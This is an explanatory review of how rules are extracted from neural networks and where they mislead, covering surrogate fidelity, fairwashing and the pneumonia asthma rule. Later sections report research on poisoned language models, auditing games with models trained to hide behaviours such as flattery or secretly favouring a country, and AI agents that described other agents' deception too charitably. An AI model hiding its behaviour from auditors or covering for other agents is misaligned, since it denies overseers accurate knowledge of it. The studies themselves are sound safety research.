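Of the 485 neurons located for arithmetic, 241 received a good rule. Across all six main combinations of model and task, 399 of 1,749 neurons (23%) did. When the researchers guided the search with deliberately wrong rules, only 124 neurons received a good rule, so the conditions in the original rules seem to have helped find neurons with predictable effects.

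In all three models, every correct answer became wrong when the researchers disabled at least one of the located neurons. This is less impressive for GPT-J, which got only 2% of answers right, and its 115 rules are not much help in understanding how a model does arithmetic successfully. More surprisingly, disabling one of these neurons corrected 72.8% of Qwen2-7B's wrong answers. This isn't a practical way to improve the model, because someone would need to know which neuron to disable for each problem, but it suggests that some neurons interfere with answers the model could otherwise get right.

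The group search is fast, but it misses some neurons. Sovrano and colleagues checked part of it by disabling every candidate neuron separately. In Qwen2-7B, they found 160 neurons that turned correct answers wrong when disabled. MechaRule found 120 of these with about 2% of the tests, including all 48 that changed at least half of the outcomes. It found only 11 of the 168 neurons that turned wrong answers right when disabled.

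The rules predict what happens when a neuron is disabled, which is not quite the same as describing what the neuron does. Suppose disabling a neuron makes the model fail on problems whose answers are between 175 and 200. The neuron might help produce those answers, or it might carry something that every problem needs but that other neurons can replace outside that range. Sovrano and colleagues accept that their evidence shows a neuron is necessary for some answers but not that it is sufficient, and that a readable rule doesn't prove the mechanism works by rules. A neuron could also have a simple trigger that is missing from the list of conditions.

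### Rules that a language model writes

In MechaRule, a language model supplies the conditions. A language model can also write entire rules, but those rules describe something different. *Coding LLMs Can Be Harnessed to Learn Interpretable Models from Data* (Kumar, Cohen and Cohen, 2026) presents CLIPPER, which uses a coding model to write rules about a set of labelled examples, such as customers labelled by whether they cancelled a phone contract.

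In each round, CLIPPER shows the coding model up to 100 examples and asks for one rule as a short Python function. It tests the rule on all the training data and, if the rule is good enough, gives it a weight of roughly

α = ½ log(p / q),

where p and q are the shares of the examples' total weight that belong to positive and negative examples matching the rule. Suppose these are 20% and 5%. Then α is about 0.69, and CLIPPER halves the weight of the matching positive examples and doubles that of the matching negative ones, so both now have 10%. The next sample will therefore contain more of the examples that the rules so far get wrong. To classify a new case, CLIPPER adds up the weights of the rules that match it, along with a default weight, and predicts the positive class if the total is above zero. It doesn't need the language model at this stage.

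The resulting rule sets are short, with a median of 4.5 to 13.5 rules depending on the version and the amount of training data. Kumar and colleagues compared CLIPPER with SLIPPER, an older algorithm that uses the same procedure but finds each rule by a systematic search. When both used samples of 100 drawn from 1,200 training examples, the average error on seven tabular datasets was 22.5% for CLIPPER and 23.4% for SLIPPER. The gap was much wider on spam and product reviews, at 16.4% to 26.0% with 750 training examples.

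The rules' accuracy depends partly on the coding model's general knowledge. When Kumar and colleagues replaced the names of columns and categories with meaningless codes, average error rose by 1.1 percentage points. The rules still describe customers or reviews rather than the coding model, which might use quite different information if asked directly whether a customer would cancel. Replacing the labels in the training data with a language model's own answers would turn CLIPPER into a query-based extraction method, but the researchers did not test this.

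Written rules can be useful because they are separate from the model that wrote them. Kumar and colleagues cite an investigation by METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, into a hacking incident. Its researchers worked with AI agents to write simple text patterns for classifying messages, rather than having the agents classify the messages directly. Elsewhere in the investigation, agents had described other agents' reasoning and deception too charitably. A person can read a text pattern and check what it will match.

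### The limits of scale

MechaRule has been applied only to models of up to 7 billion parameters, which is small by 2026 standards, and its rules cover only some of the neurons that matter for one task. RuleSHAP has been applied to larger models, but it describes their behaviour on chosen topics without explaining how they produce it. For now, a user can get only partial answers to narrow questions by extracting rules from a large language model.

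In recent experiments, researchers have given a leading language model a network's weights and asked it what the network does. In *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming* (Goworek, Hickey and colleagues, 2026), GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 each wrote a Python translation of a network that plays the game Breakout. The models could analyse the weights but not run the network. Both programs chose the same move as the network in all 49,189 game states tested.

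However, GPT-6 Astra had written that network itself, weight by weight, instead of training it. Only 815 of the network's 20,486 weights were nonzero, and most of its units worked as simple switches. The researchers also trained networks on three new games. From these networks, Astra worked out where objects were on the board, which a person can see from a simple heat map of the first layer, but it mostly missed how the games worked.

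In *Same Fix, Different Weights*, Kundu (2026) found a similar limit with Claude Opus 5.5. Kundu trained three small language models, one each on English, Python code and Japanese in Roman letters, and gave Claude the weights of their middle layers. In all 15 runs, Claude's answer included the attention head that copies earlier text, a mechanism researchers have described many times. But Claude also named English as the training language every time, so it was apparently guessing.

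Goworek and colleagues tried the same approach on models with hidden malicious behaviour. Working only from the weights, Astra recognized the poisoned model in all ten runs when a small language model was poisoned during its original training, and in seven of ten when it was poisoned during additional training afterwards. Astra never identified the trigger or described what the poisoned model would do, and a rule would have to state both.

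## When do rules that match a model still mislead?

Researchers usually judge extracted rules by their fidelity, which is how often the rules match the model's output, and readers often infer too much from high fidelity. Suppose a bank extracts the rule that its lending network refuses anyone who has missed more than two payments, and the rule matches the network on 95% of past applications. A reader might conclude that people who miss payments default, that the network refuses them because of the missed payments, and that the rule will still match the network on next year's applications. Any of these conclusions could be false, and each needs its own test.

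| Claim about the rules | How to test it |
|---|---|
| They match the model's outputs | Compare their outputs with the model's on held-out cases |
| They are accurate about the world | Compare their outputs with what really happened |
| They use the same reasons as the model | Change one input at a time and see whether the model's output changes, or look inside the model |
| They will keep matching on new cases | Compare their outputs with the model's on cases unlike those used to build the rules |

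### Fidelity and accuracy

When there are only two classes, such as ill and healthy, fidelity and accuracy have an exact relation. Write A for the model's accuracy and F for the surrogate's fidelity. If the surrogate and the model disagree about a case, one of them must be right, because there are only two possible answers. Let p be the share of all cases where the surrogate corrects the model, and q the share where the surrogate is wrong and the model is right. These are all the disagreements, so

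1 − F = p + q.

The surrogate loses q of the model's correct answers and gains p new ones, so its accuracy is A − q + p. Replacing q with 1 − F − p gives

surrogate accuracy = A + F − 1 + 2p.

For heart disease, Craven and Shavlik reported an accuracy of 84.5% for the network and 81.8% for the tree, with a fidelity of 94.1%. The tree therefore disagreed with the network about 5.9% of patients. These figures imply that it corrected the network on 1.6% of patients and made new errors on the other 4.3%.

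The same calculation works for their other three tasks. All the figures below are shares of all test cases.

| Task | Network's errors | Errors the tree corrected | New errors the tree made |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease | 15.5% | 1.6% | 4.3% |
| Promoters | 9.4% | 5.65% | 8.65% |
| Protein coding | 5.9% | 2.45% | 5.15% |
| Voting | 7.8% | 1.35% | 2.75% |

The promoter tree is a poorer copy of the network than its accuracy suggests. It is only 3 percentage points less accurate, but it corrected more than half of the network's errors and made an even larger number of new ones. A biologist who studied the tree to find out where the network goes wrong would be wrong about most of the network's mistakes.

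Surrogates with the same fidelity can vary widely in accuracy. With the heart disease figures, p could be anything from 0 to 5.9%, so a tree with 94.1% fidelity could have been anywhere from 78.6% to 90.4% accurate. With three or more classes, the surrogate and the model can also both be wrong but predict different classes, and the share of such cases must be added to the right-hand side of the formula.

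When the outputs are numbers, a formula can also match a model closely but predict the actual outcomes less well. Researchers often score numerical predictions by R², which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for predictions no better than always guessing the average. In *Faithful to What?*, Eshbaugh (2025) trained a small neural network to predict people's medical insurance costs and fitted a linear formula to the network's outputs. The formula matched the network with an R² of 0.92 but scored only 0.67 against the actual costs. The network scored 0.87 against those costs, and a linear formula fitted directly to them scored 0.78, so anyone who wanted a simple account of insurance costs would have done better to fit the formula to the costs than to the network.

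The gap between the two linear formulas is surprisingly large. If a network had learned the true average cost for every kind of person, the best linear fit to its outputs would also be the best linear fit to the costs. The surrogate can only do worse by copying errors in the network that follow a linear pattern. If both formulas were the best possible fits on the test cases, a linear correction for those errors would raise the network's score from 0.87 to about 0.98. Such a large improvement seems unlikely, so part of the gap may come from how Eshbaugh fitted or tested the models.

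### Cases unlike the training data

In another experiment, Eshbaugh used house prices in California to test what happens when the cases change. He trained a network only on homes in the middle 80% of the income distribution, fitted a linear surrogate to the network, and tested both models on homes in the lowest and highest 10%. The errors in the table are root mean squared errors, which give large mistakes extra weight.

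| Income group | Surrogate's fidelity (R²) | Network's error | Surrogate's error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Middle 80% | about 0.65 | 0.519 | 0.718 |
| Lowest 10% | 0.289 | 0.548 | 0.676 |
| Highest 10% | about 0.65 | 0.927 | 0.841 |

In the lowest group, the surrogate no longer described the network well. Eshbaugh attributes this to highly nonlinear behaviour in the network there. R² may also have dropped partly because it measures the disagreement between the two relative to the variation in the network's outputs, which may be smaller within this group.

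In the highest group, the network's error rose so much that the surrogate became the better predictor. A user who monitored only fidelity would have missed this, because fidelity was the same as in the middle group.

Friedman had studied the same problem before his work on attention features. In *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2023) trained two-layer transformers on strings of nested brackets with 20 bracket types. The models had to predict which type of bracket closes next, which requires finding the most recent bracket that is still open. They did this almost perfectly, even for arrangements of brackets not in the training data, but their accuracy was only about 75% when brackets were nested more deeply than in training.

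The researchers then simplified the numbers that the second layer uses to decide where to attend. In one version, they kept only the few directions in which these numbers vary most. In another, they clustered the numbers and replaced each one with its cluster's centre, a step that many older methods used to extract rules from networks that read sequences.

A simplified model with only four directions left made nearly the same predictions as the original on familiar arrangements, but its predictions differed considerably on new ones, where the original still succeeded. The simplified models seemed to keep coarse information, such as whether a bracket's depth was odd or even, and to lose finer distinctions. An engineer who studied a simplified model would have expected the original to fail on inputs that it handled well.

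A third simplification made the model attend only to the highest-scoring bracket instead of spreading its attention. It erred in the opposite direction: the simplified model matched the original on everything except deeper nesting, where it did slightly better. Testing on one kind of new case was therefore not enough to show that the simplification would hold for another.

Friedman and colleagues found a similar gap in four-layer models that predicted the next character of computer code. They trained the models on Java and tested them on JavaScript, PHP and Go. The gap was largest for an attention head that seemed to copy words from earlier in the code. When they simplified this head, the model's predictions for repeated words matched the original's 75% of the time on Java and as little as 61% on the other languages. Spaces and keywords, which a model can often predict from the characters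 just before, showed hardly any gap. Java code with deeper nesting also caused no noticeable gap.

One reason may be that a network can represent an important feature weakly. *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (2024) gives a small example. With only the two strongest directions in its internal representation, a network could still identify an easy feature perfectly, but it needed at least four to identify a hard feature better than chance. If familiar cases depend mostly on easy features, a simplified model can pass every test on them and still lack features the original needs for other cases.

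All these models were small even for their time, and Friedman and colleagues simplified one part at a time. The experiments show that such failures happen, but not how often they would in a current language model or a bank's credit model.

### Predicting behaviour and explaining it

In *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) trained 270 small transformers to sort strings of round brackets into two classes. One possible rule was that a valid string has as many closing brackets as opening ones. The other also required proper nesting, so that no bracket closes before it opens. Every training string satisfied both rules or neither, so fidelity on familiar cases could not reveal which rule a model had learned.

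All 270 models classified at least 99% of familiar strings correctly, so each of the two rules would have had a fidelity of about 99% or more for every model. The researchers then tested the models on strings such as "))((", which have equal numbers of each bracket but are not properly nested. Some models accepted all of these strings, as if they were only counting brackets. Others rejected most of them. Eighteen models instead judged the new strings by whether they began with an opening bracket, a rule that would have failed on the training data.

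Li and colleagues tried to predict these differences by looking inside the models while they processed familiar strings. In some models, an attention head reliably distinguished positions where more brackets had closed than opened from other positions. Among the 180 models with two or three layers, 96% of those with such a head went on to reject most of the badly nested strings, but only 68% of those that rejected most of these strings had such a head.

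The researchers also tested the sign on models they had set aside. Given one model that followed the nesting rule and one that did not, the sign ranked them correctly 85% of the time, counting ties as half. This fell to 73% for models with a combination of depth and training settings that was missing from the other models. Ranking by size and training settings alone scored 95% in the first test but 54% in the second, barely better than guessing.

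The heads that predicted a model would follow the nesting rule did not always help it do so. When the researchers made every head attend equally to all earlier positions, models with one type of head followed the rule less often. Models with another type followed it more often, so those heads had apparently hindered the behavior they predicted. The same change reduced accuracy on familiar strings by only 0.6 percentage points on average, so a researcher who tested only on those strings might have concluded that the heads hardly mattered.

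A description can therefore predict what a model will do on new cases without identifying what causes its behaviour. That may be enough for a user who only wants to know when the model will fail, but an engineer who wants to fix the model needs to know the cause. Unlike most users, Li and colleagues also had hundreds of similar models to compare and knew in advance which rules the models might have learned.

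### Rules that use different features

Rules can rely on different features from the model even if they match its output on every case that occurs. Lakkaraju and Bastani (2019), in *How do I fool you?*, prove this with two features, x₁ and x₂, that always have the same value. The model predicts "yes" when x₂ is at least 0, and the explanation does so when x₁ is at least 0. They agree on every real case, so fidelity is 100%. But if x₂ is a feature the model should not use, such as race, and x₁ is an acceptable one, the explanation hides the model's use of x₂, which a user would object to.

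Features in real data are rarely identical, but correlated features cause the same problem. Lakkaraju and Bastani show that a misleading explanation with high fidelity exists whenever a readable set of rules can reproduce the model's outputs almost as well without the forbidden feature as with it.

The researchers tested how this affects people, using records of about 32,000 defendants released on bail. They first asked 47 law students which of 37 features a model should use to predict whether a defendant would flee or commit another crime. The students objected most to race and gender, and most wanted the model to consider earlier time in jail and earlier failures to appear in court. The researchers then built a model that used race and gender but neither of the features the students wanted. They extracted three sets of rules from it, controlling which features appeared.

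Each of 41 students saw either the model itself or one set of rules, and said whether they would trust the model enough to deploy it.

| What the students saw | Fidelity | Share who trusted the model |
|---|---|---|
| The model itself | 100% | 9.1% |
| Rules with race, gender and the wanted features | 98.9% | 10% |
| Rules with none of these features | 97.3% | 70% |
| Rules with the wanted features only | 98.2% | 88% |

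Each group had only about ten students, so the exact percentages are uncertain, but the difference is too large to dismiss. All three sets of rules had nearly the same fidelity, and the students' written reasons were mostly about whether race and gender appeared in the rules.

Rules can also err in the opposite direction, by including a feature the model ignores. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, gives the example of COMPAS, proprietary software that US courts use to estimate whether a defendant will be arrested again. Journalists at ProPublica fitted a linear model to its scores, found that the linear model depended on race, and concluded that COMPAS did too. Rudin argues that this does not follow, because COMPAS seems to be nonlinear and may use only age, criminal history and other facts correlated with race.

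Someone who can run a model can test it more directly by changing only the defendant's race in a record and seeing whether the output changes. With Lakkaraju and Bastani's model, it would change for some defendants. The test has limits, because a changed record may describe a kind of person who hardly exists. An unchanged output also doesn't show that a model treats groups equally. The health programme's algorithm did not use race as an input, but it still passed over many sick Black patients.

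Lakkaraju and Bastani suggest letting people question the model in several ways, for example by asking for rules that describe each race separately. Of six other students who could do this, only one trusted the model. Six people are too few to establish how well the approach works, and it depends on the user thinking of the right question.

### Fairwashing

A company might choose misleading rules deliberately. In *Fairwashing*, Aïvodji, Arai and colleagues (2019) define the title term as giving a false impression that a model respects some ethical value. They imagine a company that expects an audit and looks for a surrogate that matches its model but appears fairer.

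They measured unfairness as the difference between two groups' rates of favourable predictions. Suppose a model predicts a high income for 300 of 1,000 men and 170 of 1,000 women, a gap of 13 percentage points. A surrogate makes the same predictions, except that it switches 36 men from high to low income and 36 women from low to high. Its gap is only 5.8 points, but it disagrees with the model about just 72 of the 2,000 people, so its fidelity is still 96.4%. An auditor who saw only the surrogate and its fidelity would have no reason to suspect that the model's gap is 13 points.

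The researchers' algorithm, LaundryML, searches for rule lists that make the following quantity small:

(1 − β) × disagreement + β × unfairness + λ × number of rules.

Disagreement is the share of cases where the rules and the model differ. Raising β makes the search put more weight on appearing fair and less on matching the model, and raising λ gives shorter lists. The algorithm produces many lists, and a dishonest company could choose the most convenient one.

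Aïvodji and colleagues trained one model on US census records to predict whether people earn more than $50,000 and another on Florida records to predict whether offenders would reoffend. For each, they looked for the most faithful surrogate with at most half the model's unfairness.

| Data | Model's unfairness | Surrogate's unfairness | Surrogate's fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 0.13 | 0.058 | 90.8% |
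| Reoffending | 0.17 | 0.080 | 74.8% |

On the income data, gender was the second most important feature for the model but the least important for the surrogate. On the reoffending data, race ranked fifth for the model and thirteenth for the surrogate.

The income result is more worrying, because a surrogate that disagrees with the model about one offender in four should make any auditor suspicious. But even 90.8% agreement is less impressive than it sounds. A rule that gives everyone the same prediction shows no gap between groups, and it matches the model on most cases if the model gives most people that prediction.

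Explanations of single decisions are easier to manipulate, since a surrogate has to match the model on only one person. The researchers tested LaundryML on 2,634 women whom the income model had rejected, each in a group of similar people where the model's decisions showed a noticeable gap between men and women. For every woman, LaundryML found rules that also rejected her but showed no gap in that group.

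Aïvodji, Gambs and colleagues later found, in *Characterizing the risk of fairwashing* (2021), that such surrogates can also work for people outside the group they were built to satisfy, and even for other models. They conclude that fairwashing will be hard to detect, and propose measuring how widely unfairness varies among all high-fidelity surrogates. If some look fair and others don't, no single surrogate is good evidence about the model. An auditor who has the model's decisions and knows which group each person belongs to can avoid the problem by calculating the gap between groups directly from those decisions.

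### Rudin's case for readable models

Rudin argues that when much is at stake, as in bail or medicine, people should stop explaining black boxes and use models that are interpretable from the start. If the rules are the model, then by definition they match its outputs and show how it produces them, even when the cases change. Only their accuracy about the world remains in question.

She argues that explanations "must be wrong" because an explanation that matched the model completely would make the model unnecessary. If an explanation agrees with the model in 90% of cases, it is wrong in the other 10%, and a user who can't tell which cases those are can't fully trust the explanation or the model.

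Rules can sometimes match a network completely, as DeepRED's do for XOR. Rudin would then use the rules instead of the network. An imperfect surrogate could also replace the network. If a hospital would accept 81.8% accuracy instead of 84.5%, it could make its predictions with TREPAN's heart disease tree, and how well the tree matched the network would no longer matter.

Black boxes also cause practical problems that an explanation may not fix. COMPAS ignores the seriousness of the current crime, and a judge who can't see how it works may not realize that she has to consider it herself. COMPAS uses more than 130 pieces of information, and if clerks mistype 1% of them, about 73% of defendants will have at least one error in their records. Adding an explanation means the people responsible have a second model to check for faults.

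These points matter more when readable models are nearly as accurate as black boxes. Rudin says they usually are with structured data, such as tables of meaningful facts. She describes a three-rule model that predicts a new arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, people aged 21 to 23 with two or three earlier offences, and anyone with more than three earlier offences. On records from Broward County, Florida, it was about as accurate as COMPAS. In a 2018 credit-scoring competition that asked entrants to build a black box and explain it, readable models performed as well as black boxes.

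Rudin offers a technical reason to expect this. When data are limited, many different models often have nearly the same accuracy. If this collection, which she calls the Rashomon set, is large and varied enough, it probably contains a readable model. The argument is plausible but doesn't guarantee that a readable model exists, and Rudin acknowledges that finding one can take a lot of computing and expert time.

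Craven and Shavlik's networks beat ordinary decision trees on all four tasks, but this may show the weakness of C4.5, the algorithm that built the trees, rather than of readable models in general. C4.5 chooses one question at a time and never reconsiders, and Rudin argues that such methods can produce trees that are both larger and less accurate than necessary.

Rudin proposes that governments forbid black boxes for certain high-stakes decisions where an interpretable model performs equally well. A weaker rule would require anyone introducing a black box to report how accurate interpretable methods are on the same task. This seems easier to defend, since it would show how much accuracy the black box adds in each case without assuming the answer in advance.

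### What an approximation can still offer

Rudin's proposal does little for people who can't choose the model. Aïvodji and colleagues note that building a transparent model requires the cooperation of whoever trains and uses it. A refused applicant or an outside auditor has to deal with the model the bank already has. No one has a readable replacement for a general-purpose language model either. Rudin describes image classifiers that compare parts of a picture with typical examples and are about as accurate as the networks they came from, but classifying images is a much narrower task.

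Other critics of Rudin reject the idea that an explanation has to be exact. Sullivan (2024), in *SIDEs*, points out that scientists have long used idealizations, or deliberate distortions, in their theories. An engineer may ignore air resistance when calculating how a heavy object falls, because she knows it makes little difference. Sullivan sees the task as separating idealizations like this from deceptive explanations.

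The bail rules show where the line between simplification and deception might fall. Leaving out a feature that hardly affects the outputs can be reasonable, but leaving out race is deceptive if the reader wants to know whether the model uses it, even if the rules match 98.2% of the model's outputs. The same rules could be a good idealization for a court administrator who only needs to estimate how many defendants the model will rate as risky.

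*In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability* (2024) gives conditions for a useful approximation, including that it makes testable predictions and specifies where it applies. For extracted rules, this would mean reporting fidelity for each branch, as Johansson and colleagues do, and the range of cases tested. Users could then see which rules to rely on, and this would weaken Rudin's objection that they can't know which explanations are wrong.

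Hatherley, Munch and Bjerring (2025), in *In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI*, add that doctors rely on explanations from human experts that often don't describe how those experts reached their judgements. They argue that an approximate explanation can still help a doctor predict how a model's output would change with the patient's data, and so decide how much weight to give that output. This benefit is modest and depends on the approximation being accurate for the kind of change the doctor has in mind. They also accept that such explanations can't justify a model's output on their own, and suggest combining them with information about the model's reliability, its training data and the people who built it.

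Rudin accepts that many so-called explanations are useful summaries of a model's predictions, and suggests calling them that. But a better name might not stop them from misleading people. Lakkaraju and Bastani told the students in their study beforehand that the rules showed only correlations, not causes, yet most of those who saw rules that left out race and gender still trusted the model.

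## Can an explanation show that a model is solving the wrong problem?

Extracted rules can hide a model's faults, but in one case a readable rule exposed a serious fault. In the mid-1990s, a University of Pittsburgh project set out to predict which pneumonia patients doctors could safely treat at home, using records on 14,199 adults from 78 US hospitals. About 11% of these patients had died. *An evaluation of machine-learning methods for predicting pneumonia mortality* (Cooper, Aliferis and colleagues, 1997) compared eight models on these records, including a neural network, a logistic regression and a set of if-then rules. For every model, the death rate was below 1.5% among the roughly 30% of patients with the lowest predicted risk.

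The researchers had already dealt with one difference between the training objective and the doctors' problem. In *The Use of Misclassification Costs To Learn Rule-based Decision Support Models*, Ambrosino, Buchanan and colleagues (1995) penalized the rules more for rating a dying patient low-risk than for rating a survivor high-risk. The doctors wanted a survival rate of about 99% among patients rated low-risk. A rule set that achieved this was only 44.6% accurate, compared with 89.9% for the most accurate one, because it rated most survivors high-risk.

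They also knew that every patient in the data had been in hospital. Cooper and colleagues say they therefore had to assume that a patient with a very low risk of death in hospital would also have a very low risk at home.

### The asthma rule

One of the rules showed where that assumption failed. In *Intelligible Models for HealthCare*, Caruana, Lou and colleagues (2015) report that the rule-learning program found a lower risk of death among pneumonia patients with a history of asthma. Doctors consider asthma a serious danger in pneumonia. In *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care* (2017), Caruana recalls asking the project's doctors about the rule. They thought the pattern was probably real, because people with asthma notice breathing trouble early and hospitals treat them aggressively, often in intensive care, so successfully that they died less often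 than other patients. Neither account describes a test of this explanation against treatment records, but it is hard to think of a better one.

For a patient with recorded facts x, the models estimated

P(death | x, usual hospital care),

while a doctor deciding whom to send home needs

P(death | x, treatment at home).

Suppose that 5% of asthma patients die with intensive care and 20% would die at home. The doctor needs the 20% figure, but a model that predicts it will look badly wrong on held-out hospital records, while one that predicts 5% will look excellent, because the patients in those records also received intensive care. Lipton points out that if the doctor sent patients home because of the 5% prediction, they would lose the treatment that had made it accurate.

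The neural network was the most accurate model, and the researchers assumed that it had learned the same pattern. On one dataset, its AUC was 0.86, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression. AUC is the chance that a model assigns a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient who died than to a randomly chosen patient who survived. On the data that Cooper and colleagues used, the network's lead was only about 0.02.

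The researchers could have fixed the network's asthma problem by removing the asthma feature, retraining without asthma patients, or changing those patients' recorded outcomes. They rejected the network because they had no way to find out what else needed fixing. For example, if pregnant women also received unusually aggressive care, the network might have learned to send them home. The researchers chose logistic regression for use on patients instead. It had learned the asthma pattern too, but they could correct that by changing one weight.

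Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues reanalyzed the data on the 14,199 patients with a more accurate readable model. It adds up a separate risk score for each feature, plus scores for ten pairs of features. A doctor can view each score as a graph and redraw it. The model's AUC was 0.857, compared with 0.843 for logistic regression. The graphs again showed the asthma pattern, as well as lower risk for patients with chronic lung disease or a history of chest pain. Caruana and colleagues suspect that these patients had also received earlier and more aggressive care.

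Caruana later added heart disease to the list, and noted that the original program had learned no rules about chest pain or heart disease. A doctor who read all its rules and removed the one about asthma might have thought the problem was solved. The readable rules gave a useful warning about the network, but they were a separate model and could not show all the network's faults.

Caruana also points out that the asthma pattern is a fault only for some purposes. A health insurer that wants to forecast deaths under normal care should keep it.

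### Faults that look reasonable

The asthma rule was easy to question because it contradicted what doctors knew, but many models with the wrong target have explanations that fit what experts know. The algorithm that Obermeyer and colleagues studied predicted medical costs. A faithful explanation of it would probably show higher scores for people with more illnesses, medicines and hospital stays, and a doctor would expect the same from a model of medical need. She could notice the fault only if she already knew that Black patients cost less than equally sick White patients, which the explanation would not show.

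*Falsifying Discriminant Validity of Predictive Algorithms* (Coston, 2026) gives a British example. The Department for Work and Pensions wanted to find fraudulent benefit claims, but the outcome it used was whether a claim contained an inaccuracy, which could be an honest mistake. Suppose an extracted rule flagged claims from people whose income changes every month. The rule would mislead an investigator who accepted it as a sign of fraud, but it would inform a welfare adviser who knew that such claims are hard to fill in correctly.

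### Experiments with planted faults

In both examples, the reader needs to know what to look for. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, tested how much this matters. A spurious correlation is a pattern in the training data that has no meaningful connection to the task. In one task, a network estimated a child's stage of development from an X-ray of the hand. The researchers pasted a hospital's tag onto all the training images of children before puberty, so that the network could learn to recognize the tag instead of the bones. In other versions, they added stripes or blurred the background.

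They counted a network as faulty if adding the signal to a new image switched its answer to the matching class more than 85% of the time, and as sound if this happened less than 10% of the time. They then tried three kinds of explanation: heat maps, which show which parts of an image affect the output; concept scores, which measure how much the output depends on something the user has named, such as stripes; and lists of the training images that most influenced a prediction.

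When an image contained the tag, the heat maps of both the faulty network and the sound one highlighted it. The researchers compared each map with an ideal one that highlights only the tag, using a similarity score that is close to 0 for unrelated images and 1 for identical ones. With the simplest heat-map method, the faulty network's maps scored 0.65 on the hand X-rays and the sound network's scored 0.56. On photographs of dogs, the sound network's maps scored higher, at 0.76 to 0.71. A user who saw the tag highlighted therefore could not safely conclude that the network relied on it.

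A heat map cannot highlight a tag in an image that has none. The maps of the faulty and sound networks still differed somewhat on such images, and *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) argues that some explanations may therefore reveal unknown faults. But the comparison requires a sound network, and someone who had one would have little reason to use the faulty one.

Adebayo and colleagues also asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a model before, whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier for use. They warned some participants about possible spurious signals. The table gives the median answers, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely").

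| What participants saw | Sound model, no warning | Sound model, warning | Faulty model, no warning | Faulty model, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predictions only | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| Heat maps | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Concept scores | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Adebayo and colleagues rightly conclude that, without a warning, no explanation led people to reject the faulty model. Heat maps and concept scores did each make participants less enthusiastic about it, though not opposed to it. Participants who saw either one rated the faulty model a point lower than the sound model, and a point lower than participants who saw only predictions rated it. The only median below 3 came from people who had both a warning and concept scores. Concept scores work only if someone has already thought of the right concept.

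Later methods search for suspicious features automatically. *UNMASK* (2026) tests text classifiers on cases where a cue is present but the usual label is wrong. Suppose a model that sorts film reviews has learned to associate "Oscar" with praise. It will mistake negative reviews for positive ones more often when they contain "Oscar". This comparison can show that the model relies on a cue, but a model that relied on "wonderful" would produce the same result, so a person or another program still has to judge whether the model should rely on that cue.

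### Looking for hidden behaviour in language models

A language model has too many possible faults for anyone to list. Researchers therefore use auditing games, in which they train a fault into a model and see whether an auditor can find it without being told what it is. Marks and colleagues (2025) did this with a hidden objective. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) provides 56 models for such games, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users, opposing AI regulation or secretly favouring a country, and each trained not to admit to it.

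The auditor was another language model, Claude Haiku 4.5, which could always chat with the model under investigation. In most conditions it had one extra tool. After each investigation it made ten guesses, and it succeeded if any was right.

With chat alone, the auditor succeeded in 35.5% of its investigations. The best tool raised this to 58.0% by giving the model ordinary text to continue, without conversation formatting. Another tool, which had the model write the user's next message instead of its own reply, raised it to 53.2%. These tools helped only when a separate language model wrote many varied prompts for them. When the auditor wrote the prompts itself, it did no better than with chat alone.

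Tools that read or alter the model's activations helped less. On the models that were easiest to audit, they raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. On models that had learned their behaviour from example conversations, they made almost no difference. One tool, meant to make the model more honest, lowered the overall rate to 22.3%. Sheshadri and colleagues found that some tools produced good evidence that the auditor failed to use, because it called the tool too rarely, couldn't separate the evidence from noise, or didn't form a hypothesis from it. The auditor was Haiku 4.5, a small model from 2025, and a stronger one might do better.

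Auditing games also depend on the model actually showing the planted behaviour. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) screened 13 AuditBench models before testing its own method. To pass, a model had to show its behaviour in more than half of its answers to prompts designed to trigger it, and clearly more often than an ordinary model. Only seven passed, and the new method worked on all of them, but planted behaviour is easier to find in models that show it this readily.

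Success in these games may not carry over to faults that nobody planted. *Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) collected odd behaviour from language models' responses to real users' prompts. In one case, Gemma-3-27B had to explain a short function called randomNum(max, min). It misstated the range of the function's results in 26 of 30 attempts. When the researchers renamed the inputs "a" and "b", it did so only once in 30, which showed that the original names had caused the mistake.

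They then gave Claude Opus 4.8 a transcript and a proposed change to the prompt, and asked whether the change would affect the behaviour. In some trials, it could use one of three tools that describe a model's activations, all of which had helped in earlier auditing games. None of the tools improved its predictions. They didn't help predictors from OpenAI and Google either, and an overnight search for better instructions didn't change the result.

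The tools' descriptions usually mentioned both the part of the prompt that mattered and the behaviour, but they almost never connected the two. For one tool, the descriptions explicitly stated a cause in only 0.6% of the cases where a change affected the behaviour. The asthma rule, by contrast, linked a feature to a prediction, so a doctor could disagree with it. Karvonen and colleagues didn't let the predictor edit prompts or activations, because it could then have found the answer by experiment. In practice, anyone who can run a model can do such experiments, and a full investigation of one behaviour cost the researchers about $1 to $2.

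### Testing what else a model predicts

Coston and colleagues propose a check that doesn't need an explanation. It tests for discriminant validity, a requirement from psychology that a measure should not capture something it isn't meant to. They give the example of tests of social intelligence, which have been hard to tell apart from tests of mental alertness. For a predictive model, this means it should predict an acceptable outcome better than an unacceptable one.

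The analyst needs a set of people for whom the model's score and both outcomes are known. The simplest version of the test has four steps.

1. Convert the model's score into a probability of each outcome separately, using some of the data for calibration.
2. For each remaining person, calculate how far each probability was from what happened. Call the loss for the acceptable outcome Lₐ and the loss for the unacceptable one Lᵤ.
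3. Take the difference, Lᵤ − Lₐ. It is positive if the model predicted the acceptable outcome better.
4. Use a statistical test to check whether the differences are reliably above zero.

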